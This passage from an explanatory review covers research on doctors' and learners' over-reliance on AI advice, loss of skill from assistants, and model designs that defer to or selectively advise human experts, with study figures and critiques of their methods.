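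Automation bias explains only part of that gap. The comparison group could consult correct recommendations, so a doctor who ignored a wrong one would still have lacked the help that group received. A third group working without the model would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled. Sánchez adds that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Still, the course was not enough to protect the doctors from wrong recommendations.

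A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in using AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

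The traffic light differed from one recommendation to the next, so it could help where the "Verify" label in Skitka's cockpit simulation had failed. But the researchers tested the two cues together, so the general accuracy figure may have contributed. They had also planted the errors. Other models may be worse at spotting mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, since models can share misconceptions. The light would stay green when they missed a mistake.

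### Wrong labels and contrary outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians that tested whether doctors stop believing a program once its advice turns out badly. The supposed AI gave a label rather than a written answer, but the experiments are relevant to any assistant whose advice doctors could compare with results.

The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. For each patient, they saw an AI label marking the patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way.

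| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients, as judged (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients, as judged (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices made their error hard to notice. In the second experiment, an average physician gave the drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 16 recovered, and to about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients, of whom about eight recovered. Someone who remembered the recoveries after treatment would conclude that the drug worked, and that it worked better for the first group. To find the error, the physician had to compare recovery rates with and without the drug. Few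 people keep such a count in their heads, and only about seven "highly sensitive" patients went untreated.

This explains why feedback helped less here than in Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation, where a warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. One patient's recovery can't show that a label is wrong. A hospital that wants doctors to learn from results would have to calculate the rates for them, and would need some variation in who gets the treatment. The experiments did not test showing doctors these rates.

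The physicians had reasons to defer, since they knew nothing about the disease and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have strong grounds not to. The error also does not seem to be specific to AI, because Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public whose instructions did not attribute the labels to AI. Deference can explain the treatment decisions better than the final judgements, which the physicians made after seeing 60 outcomes.

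### Learning to program with an assistant

The colonoscopy studies tested whether experts lose a skill they already have, but a beginner who works with an assistant may never acquire the skill. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people develop abilities by attempting, failing and revising, so an assistant that does these things for a learner may keep the learner from developing the ability.

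*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

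Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average quiz scores as 50% with AI and 67% without, but the difference in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, not 17. Programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, but all of them completed the second task, while four of the 26 without AI did not. The largest gap in the quiz was on debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Programmers without AI had encountered more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, which may be how they learned.

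Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
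| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI, and took no longer on average than the other 12. Asking for explanations may have removed the harm, but the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more able or more curious to begin with. To test whether explanations help, an experiment would have to assign people to each way of working.

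Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, so it does not measure what they would remember a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, which need fewer questions from the user, but they did not test one.

*AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) found that beginners mostly asked AI to fix immediate problems. How they asked for help was more clearly related to how often they submitted code than to their task scores, so a teacher may not notice differences in how students ask for help from their marks.

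### Giving up sooner

A learner who gets used to quick answers might also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 online participants. Some worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, and others did so without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

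| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could avoid this by having it solve the problems for them. Including a few people who failed an attention check, the exclusions removed 43 of 163 people without AI and only six of 191 with it, so the group without AI lost most of its weakest members. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

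In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% solved by people who had never had AI. This suggests that hints do no harm, but the people who asked for them may have been unusually diligent. People who had the assistant and did not use it solved 89%. They had worked unaided, just like the group without AI, so their higher score probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. The test beforehand found no significant differences between these groups, but it had only three easy problems.

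Ten or fifteen minutes is too short to lose the ability to add fractions. The participants with AI had less practice, and may have been less inclined to work once the help disappeared. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the results don't show whether the effect fades within hours or builds up over months of use.

### Cheap help and costly help

Charging for help is one way to make people think for themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people arrange six objects in order by following a set of clues. Each correct puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents in the middle part of the session. In that part, one group could pay 0.1 points to learn the position of one object, another could pay 0.18 points, and a third had no help. The help came from a simulated assistant that was always right.

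Someone who bought five of the six positions would have all six and keep half a point at the low price, but only a tenth of a point at the high price. People asked for help 6.7 times on average at the low price and 3.3 times at the high price. Everyone then solved more puzzles without help. The table shows how much faster they had become since the start of the session.

| Help available earlier | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute | Seconds per puzzle at the end |
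|---|---|---|
| None | 1.95 | 92 |
| At the high price | 1.66 | 87 |
| At the low price | 1.32 | 112 |

People whose help had been cheap were as accurate at the end as the others, but slower. The evidence is weak, because the differences in requests and in gains met only a lenient standard of significance. But Wu and colleagues assigned the prices at random, so this comparison does not depend on who chose to ask, unlike the one between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

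The time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement better than the number of requests did. Once the analysis accounted for that time and for initial ability, the number of requests no longer predicted improvement. Someone who works on a puzzle for a minute and then asks for help three times may learn more than someone who asks once at the start.

### What it costs to keep people thinking

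These results favour assistants that leave part of the work to the user, though so far the benefit has mostly been avoiding harm. Liu and colleagues describe a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A tutoring version that supported students' own work reduced this harm but did not remove it. Wu and colleagues cite other research suggesting that assistance can help people learn when it builds their understanding instead of letting them skip the task.

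Asking an assistant only about concepts can take little extra time. Programmers who did so took 22 minutes, compared with 19.5 for those who had the assistant write everything. Asking for the user's own answer first may also lower scores only slightly. In the trial with 70 clinicians, those who assessed the case before seeing the program's opinion scored only three points lower than those who saw it first, a difference that could be due to chance. A clinician who always answers first also gets practice on every case.

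Delays and prices are a greater burden when the user has nothing to learn. An expert who asks an assistant to write her hundredth routine script gains nothing from a hint, and a doctor in an emergency can't wait for a series of questions. A designer could let users choose between a full answer and guided help, as some companies already do. Anthropic mentions learning modes in its own Claude Code and in ChatGPT. But a learner with a deadline can switch the mode off, and Liu and colleagues expect such measures to help only a little while complete answers remain so easy to get.

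Feedback could show learners what they give up by using an assistant. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people were slower when they later worked without the assistant than they had been with it. A programmer who finishes every task with an assistant may also not know how much she could do alone. The assistant could occasionally offer a short problem to solve unaided and show the result beside her assisted work. This would take a few minutes, and she could see from it whether she needs the slower mode.

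### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Some losses of skill may not matter. People have stopped practising many things that machines do well, and time spent on an obsolete skill is time not spent on a useful one. If someone expects to need a skill *n* times, lacking it would cost *L* each time, and learning it costs *C*, then learning pays when

*nL* > *C*

A programmer who spends an extra 2.5 minutes understanding a library recovers the time if that understanding later saves her ten minutes on a single fault. If she is writing a script that she will run once and delete, she may never recover it. As assistants improve, she will need many skills less often, which is the strongest reason to stop maintaining them. But any estimate of how often she will need a skill has to include the times when she must check the assistant's work and when she has no assistant.

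The argument works well for remembering the exact syntax of a programming language. A syntax error usually stops the program from running, so people can notice it without remembering the syntax, and an assistant can fix it in seconds. This is partly why Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz. The argument works badly for debugging, because code can run and still give wrong results, which somebody has to recognise.

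Fractions are a harder case. An adult with a calculator may lose little by forgetting how to divide them, but Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never learns fractions can't go on to algebra and misses everything else that depends on them. A skill can therefore be worth teaching even if few adults use it directly.

Diagnosis from a written summary may become a skill that fewer doctors need. If a program is right so often that doctors' corrections do more harm than good, it is hard to justify keeping every doctor trained to check it. But doctors would still have to examine patients and decide which facts belong in the summary, which is hard to do without some idea of what the diagnosis might be. A hospital would also need a few people who can diagnose without the program, to test it on new kinds of patient and take over if it fails. They would need to diagnose cases unaided regularly,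 and the hospital would have to train their successors.

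## Training a model for the person who will use it

A hospital that keeps some doctors able to work without a program can also look for one that suits them. Developers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible and think about its users afterwards. They could instead train it to get the best results from the person and the model together. Those results depend on which recommendations people accept and which cases they handle better themselves.

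### When more accuracy changes nothing

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, analysed a person who can either accept a recommendation or ignore it and do the task alone. A correct decision is worth 1 and an error costs *B*. Doing the task oneself also costs *L* in time and effort. If the person is right with probability *a* and the recommendation is right with probability *c*, accepting is worth *c* − (1 − *c*)*B*, and doing the task is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)*B* − *L*. The person should therefore accept when

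*c* ≥ *a* − *L*/(1 + *B*)

Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time, *B* is 1 and *L* is 0.10. The threshold is 0.90 − 0.10/2 = 0.85. She should accept some recommendations that are slightly less reliable than her own judgement, because accepting them saves her effort.

Now suppose that the program assigns 95% confidence to its answer in 60 cases out of 100 and 60% confidence in the other 40, and that these figures are accurate. The doctor accepts the 60 high-confidence recommendations and decides the other 40 cases herself. The table compares this program with two alternatives.

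| Program | Accuracy on the 60 cases | Accuracy on the 40 cases | Overall accuracy | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% | 81% | 82.0 |
| Better on the 40 | 95% | 80% | 89% | 82.0 |
| Better on the 60, worse on the 40 | 98% | 50% | 79% | 85.6 |

The second program is much more accurate than the first, but only in cases that stay below the threshold, where the doctor ignores the program. The third is the least accurate but gives the best joint result. A developer faces this choice only when a model can't do well on everything, for example because it has a simple form.

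Getting a model to make this exchange is harder than the example suggests. The researchers took four real datasets, on credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, and trained two types of model on each, first for accuracy and then for joint value. They calculated what an ideal user would have done rather than testing real users. Expected joint value, which depends on the model's own confidence, rose in six of the eight comparisons. But when they counted the right and wrong decisions that would have followed, joint value fell in all eight. For now, a developer may do better to apply the formula to decisions counted on real cases, and use the results to choose between finished models.

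The ideal user also knows her own accuracy and believes the program's confidence figures, but real users may do neither. For instance, the quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournament hardly used the figures.

### Updates that break what users have learned

People who don't rely on confidence figures can still learn from experience where a program goes wrong, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The program is 95% accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes mistakes on elderly patients. She accepts these wrong predictions because she still trusts the program on that group.

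The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective. A program gave a recommendation that was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a rule, so it might be wrong about every blue square, for example. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the correct answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Someone who accepted everything would break even on average, so workers could profit only by learning when the program erred.

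Halfway through the 150 objects, some workers received an updated program that was right 85% of the time. Workers did better when the update only removed errors, leaving the program wrong only about small blue squares. When the updated program was wrong about new kinds of object, they did worse than workers who had kept the old one.

The payoffs help explain this. A worker who knows exactly when the program errs earns an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. A worker who accepts one new error in every 80 objects loses that 0.2-cent gain. Where mistakes cost less, a more accurate update would be more likely to be worthwhile despite the disruption. Performance steadied again once workers had learned the new pattern of errors, so the harm may be temporary if users find out about their mistakes quickly.

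A developer can measure the risk before releasing an update:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

When the researchers retrained models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the new versions distinguished cases better, but their compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. They improved compatibility by adding a training penalty for errors on cases the old version had got right. A small improvement reduced accuracy only slightly, but a large one could reduce it a lot.

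Different users rely on a program in different cases, so an update may suit one user but not another. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes a way to fit the update to each user. In one test, where groups in a dataset, such as husbands and wives, represented users, the best method improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by 4% to about 60%.

### Leaving a case to the person

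Even a compatible program leaves its user to judge every recommendation. With deferral, the program decides some cases and leaves the rest to the person. Earlier methods let a program decline a case at a fixed cost, regardless of who would take it over. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost with the loss to be expected from the person's own decision:

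total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − *s*) × program's loss + *s* × person's loss]

Here *s* is 1 if the program defers and 0 if it decides. They give the example of melanomas without pigment, which a program may often miss. If the doctor misses them even more often, the program should decide these cases despite its uncertainty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when every error counts equally, the best rule is for the program to defer a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the program to be right about it. The table applies this rule to three imaginary photographs of skin and compares it with deferring whenever the program's confidence is below 80%.

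| Photograph | Program's chance of being right | Doctor's chance of being right | Who decides, by program's confidence alone | Who decides, by comparing the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 0.95 | 0.90 | Program | Program |
| Mole beside a scar | 0.60 | 0.85 | Doctor | Doctor |
| Growth without pigment | 0.65 | 0.50 | Doctor | Program |
| Expected right answers | 2.20 | 2.25 | 2.30 | 2.45 |

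The two rules differ only on the third photograph, where the doctor would be guessing. A hospital can also count the doctor's time. If it treats the time she spends on a case as equal to 0.3 of an error, the program should decide the second case too, because her advantage there is only 0.25.

To train such a program, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to its list of possible answers. The loss on each training example is

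−log *p*(right answer) − *m* log *p*(defer)

where *p* is the probability the program gives to an answer, and *m* is 1 if the expert got that example right and 0 otherwise. Training always rewards the right answer, but rewards deferring only where the expert was right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a flexible enough model that minimises this loss on average will follow the best rule.

Training both parts together also lets a limited model focus on the cases where the person needs it. In one example, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups. A simple model trained on everyone does badly on both groups, while one trained to account for the expert can learn the smaller group well and defer to the expert on the larger one.

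### A test on medical images

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a deferral system from Google that appeared in a medical journal in 2023. CoDoC adds a second, much simpler model that uses the diagnostic program's confidence score to determine whether to accept the program's answer or leave the case to doctors. The second model learns from past cases for which the score, the doctors' opinion and the true diagnosis are all known. This avoids retraining the diagnostic program, which regulators or the manufacturer may not allow.

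The researchers tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| Who decided | Cancers caught | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% |

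In the last row, CoDoC caught about as many cancers as two readers did and would have recalled roughly 200 fewer healthy women, with 66% less work for the readers. The paper reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, although its table implies about 20%. It also describes the version that deferred to one reader as more accurate than two readers, but that version caught about 13 fewer cancers. The researchers judged that detection was no worse, but they allowed for a loss of up to five percentage points.

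With CoDoC, no doctor looks at the cases left to the program, whereas at least one radiologist read every examination in the Swedish MASAI trial. The evidence for CoDoC is also weaker, because no doctor worked with it. The researchers combined the program's answers with decisions that doctors had already made in ordinary screening. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical.

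Deferral can help only if the program and the doctors make mistakes on different cases and the confidence score gives some indication of which. For chest X-rays from people who might have tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false alarms with three of five commercial programs. The researchers found that no way of deferring by confidence score would have significantly improved the other two. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports a more favourable result for judging liver scarring from scans. Radiologists were better at recognising the most advanced stage and the model was better at early stages, so dividing the cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

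Deferral methods also differ in how much work they leave for people. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to a deferral method for detecting fluid around the lungs. Both methods had the same accuracy score, but the new one deferred 36% of patients and the old one 69%. A clinic short of radiologists might be able to use only the new method.

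### Advising only when it should help

Courts and hospitals may want a person to make every decision, in which case a program can decide only whether to give advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 online participants estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release. Each participant judged 50 defendants, making an estimate each time before seeing any advice. A model then used that estimate to decide whether to show the participant a risk algorithm's estimate. The model had learned from an earlier experiment when the algorithm tended to be closer to the truth than the person.

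The score in the table is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over all estimates. In the last two columns, any estimate above 30% counts as high risk.

| When participants saw advice | Score | Defendants rated high-risk who kept the terms | Defendants rated low-risk who broke the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
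| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Only when it was truly closer | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The first percentage is out of all defendants who kept the terms, and the second is out of all who broke them. Selective advice gave a better score than constant advice, but the algorithm alone scored better than both, at about 0.80. On a measure that does not square the errors, people with selective advice did better than the algorithm. The last row shows how much a better model of when to advise could add, but no real program could match that result, which requires knowing the outcome in advance.

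The improvement came with more missed violators. If 300 of 1,000 defendants would break the terms, selective advice would lead to about 106 fewer false alarms and 29 more misses than constant advice. A court that considers a miss more than about four times as bad as a false alarm should prefer constant advice at this cut-off.

People also responded more strongly to advice they saw less often. They adopted the algorithm's exact figure 68% of the time when it appeared at random and 31% of the time when it always appeared. In the random group, those who happened to see it less often were more likely to adopt it. This resembles the response to hospital alerts, but here the value of each piece of advice did not depend on how often advice appeared. Noti and Chen suggest that people get used to constant advice, though the experiment did not test the cause.

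Constant advice had the less obvious drawback of discouraging participants from putting the risk at zero. Participants who never saw advice did so in 10.5% of their estimates, and these estimates were more accurate than their others. The algorithm never put the risk at zero, and participants who always saw its figures almost never did either. Those who saw advice only for some estimates still did so 11% of the time. People who imitate an algorithm may become less useful as a check on it, because they stop making judgements that differ from its own.

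A program can also choose when to give advice by predicting how the user will react. The system in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) offers advice only when it predicts that the person will probably accept it, which avoids wasting their time. However, it will give no advice when a stubborn person is badly wrong.

When a doctor and a model disagree, that may be a useful signal to show the doctor the model's diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes a test of a language model trained to recognise and explain its uncertainty. On 200 cases, medical experts using it became better at recognising uncertainty but hardly more accurate. Their first diagnosis differed from the model's in 42 cases and was wrong in 28 of them. Showing the model's diagnosis only in those 42 cases would have drawn attention to 28 of the experts'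 38 errors. It might not have corrected many of them, because the model could also have been wrong.

### Training for the user's skill

A program could also choose its help according to what the user will learn from it. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this with a task in which people chose the better of two sets of exercises for an imaginary person. The program could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that showed the recommendation when clicked.

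The researchers first gave 142 people these kinds of help largely at random. They then used the results to calculate which kind worked best in each situation, according to

reward = (1 − *w*) × right answer now + *w* × right answer later without help

The resulting policy (a rule for choosing what help to give) aims only at accuracy when *w* is 0 and only at learning when *w* is 1. The researchers made separate policies for people who enjoy hard thinking and people who don't, and tested them in two experiments with 316 and 964 participants.

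In both experiments, people using the accuracy policies were more accurate than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the second, those using the policies who did not enjoy hard thinking scored 77%, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. But the policies had an unrealistic advantage. The researchers built them with data on whether the AI was right on each question, and the policies mostly withheld help when it was wrong. Each question had only two options, so a program with that data could have scored 100% by recommending the other option whenever the AI was wrong. A real program can only estimate when it is wrong, so it would probably gain less from withholding help.

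Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people who did not enjoy hard thinking learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but the second experiment found no such difference. The learning policy did not significantly outperform always showing a recommendation and explanation in either experiment. The later questions also came in the same session, which typically lasted about 14 minutes in the second experiment, so these results can't show a lasting gain in skill.

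In the second experiment, people who did not enjoy hard thinking learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. The explanations on those questions were true but pointed to the worse set of exercises. People may have thought about them carefully and been persuaded. Designs that make people think may therefore not protect them from bad advice when the evidence is misleading.

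Users also differ in whether they ask for help. When people had to click a button to see the recommendation, those who enjoyed hard thinking did so 52% of the time and the others 21%. Offering help only on demand therefore often left the second group without any.

### When the person changes too

All these methods learn from how people behaved in the past, and deferral may change that behaviour. Madras and colleagues assume that the person's behaviour stays the same. But a doctor who receives only the difficult photographs has more time for each and gets less practice with ordinary ones, so she may forget what normal variation looks like. If her accuracy on moles beside scars fell from 85% to 55%, the program should decide those cases itself, since it is right 60% of the time. But it would keep deferring them until someone retrained it on her recent decisions. Tests that use recorded decisions,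 like CoDoC's, can't detect such a change.

Retraining is difficult because once the program decides a case alone, nobody knows what the doctor would have said. Court records have a similar gap, since they don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. A hospital could send doctors a small random share of the cases the program would normally keep. This would take up some of the time the program saves, but it would give doctors practice on ordinary cases and show whether their accuracy had changed.

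Even without such changes, there is rarely enough data to fit a program to one person. CoDoC's developers had 60,755 past British cases for training and tuning, including 1,198 cancers. A radiologist who reads 10,000 mammograms a year might see about 50 women with cancer. If she catches 80% of the cancers, an estimate of that rate from one year's cases would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the margin would be wider for any one kind of cancer.

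Pooling many people's decisions is more practical. Noti and Chen's model learned from 250 people's decisions and still helped new users, though a program that relies on an average can misjudge an unusual user. Researchers are working on the shortage of data. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) cites a method for deferring to a population of experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites one that handles missing expert decisions and controls how much work each expert receives.

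Users may also learn to draw conclusions when a program gives no advice. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the algorithm was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate in 37.5% of cases. From their figures, this share works out to about 66% when the model showed advice and 21% when it did not. When no advice appeared, the first estimate was therefore probably at least as good as the algorithm's. Participants could not use this information, because their first estimate then automatically became final. A judge who could still reconsider might take the lack of advice as approval and stop looking for mistakes, including in the fifth of these cases where the advice would have helped.

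In a deferral system, a missing recommendation means nearly the opposite. The program leaves a case to the doctor when it predicts that she will do better, often because the case is hard for the program. A doctor who has used both kinds of system could easily confuse the two meanings. The screen should say why there is no recommendation, for example that the program has low confidence about this image or has not assessed it. That message will also influence the doctor, so developers need to test it with the program's users.
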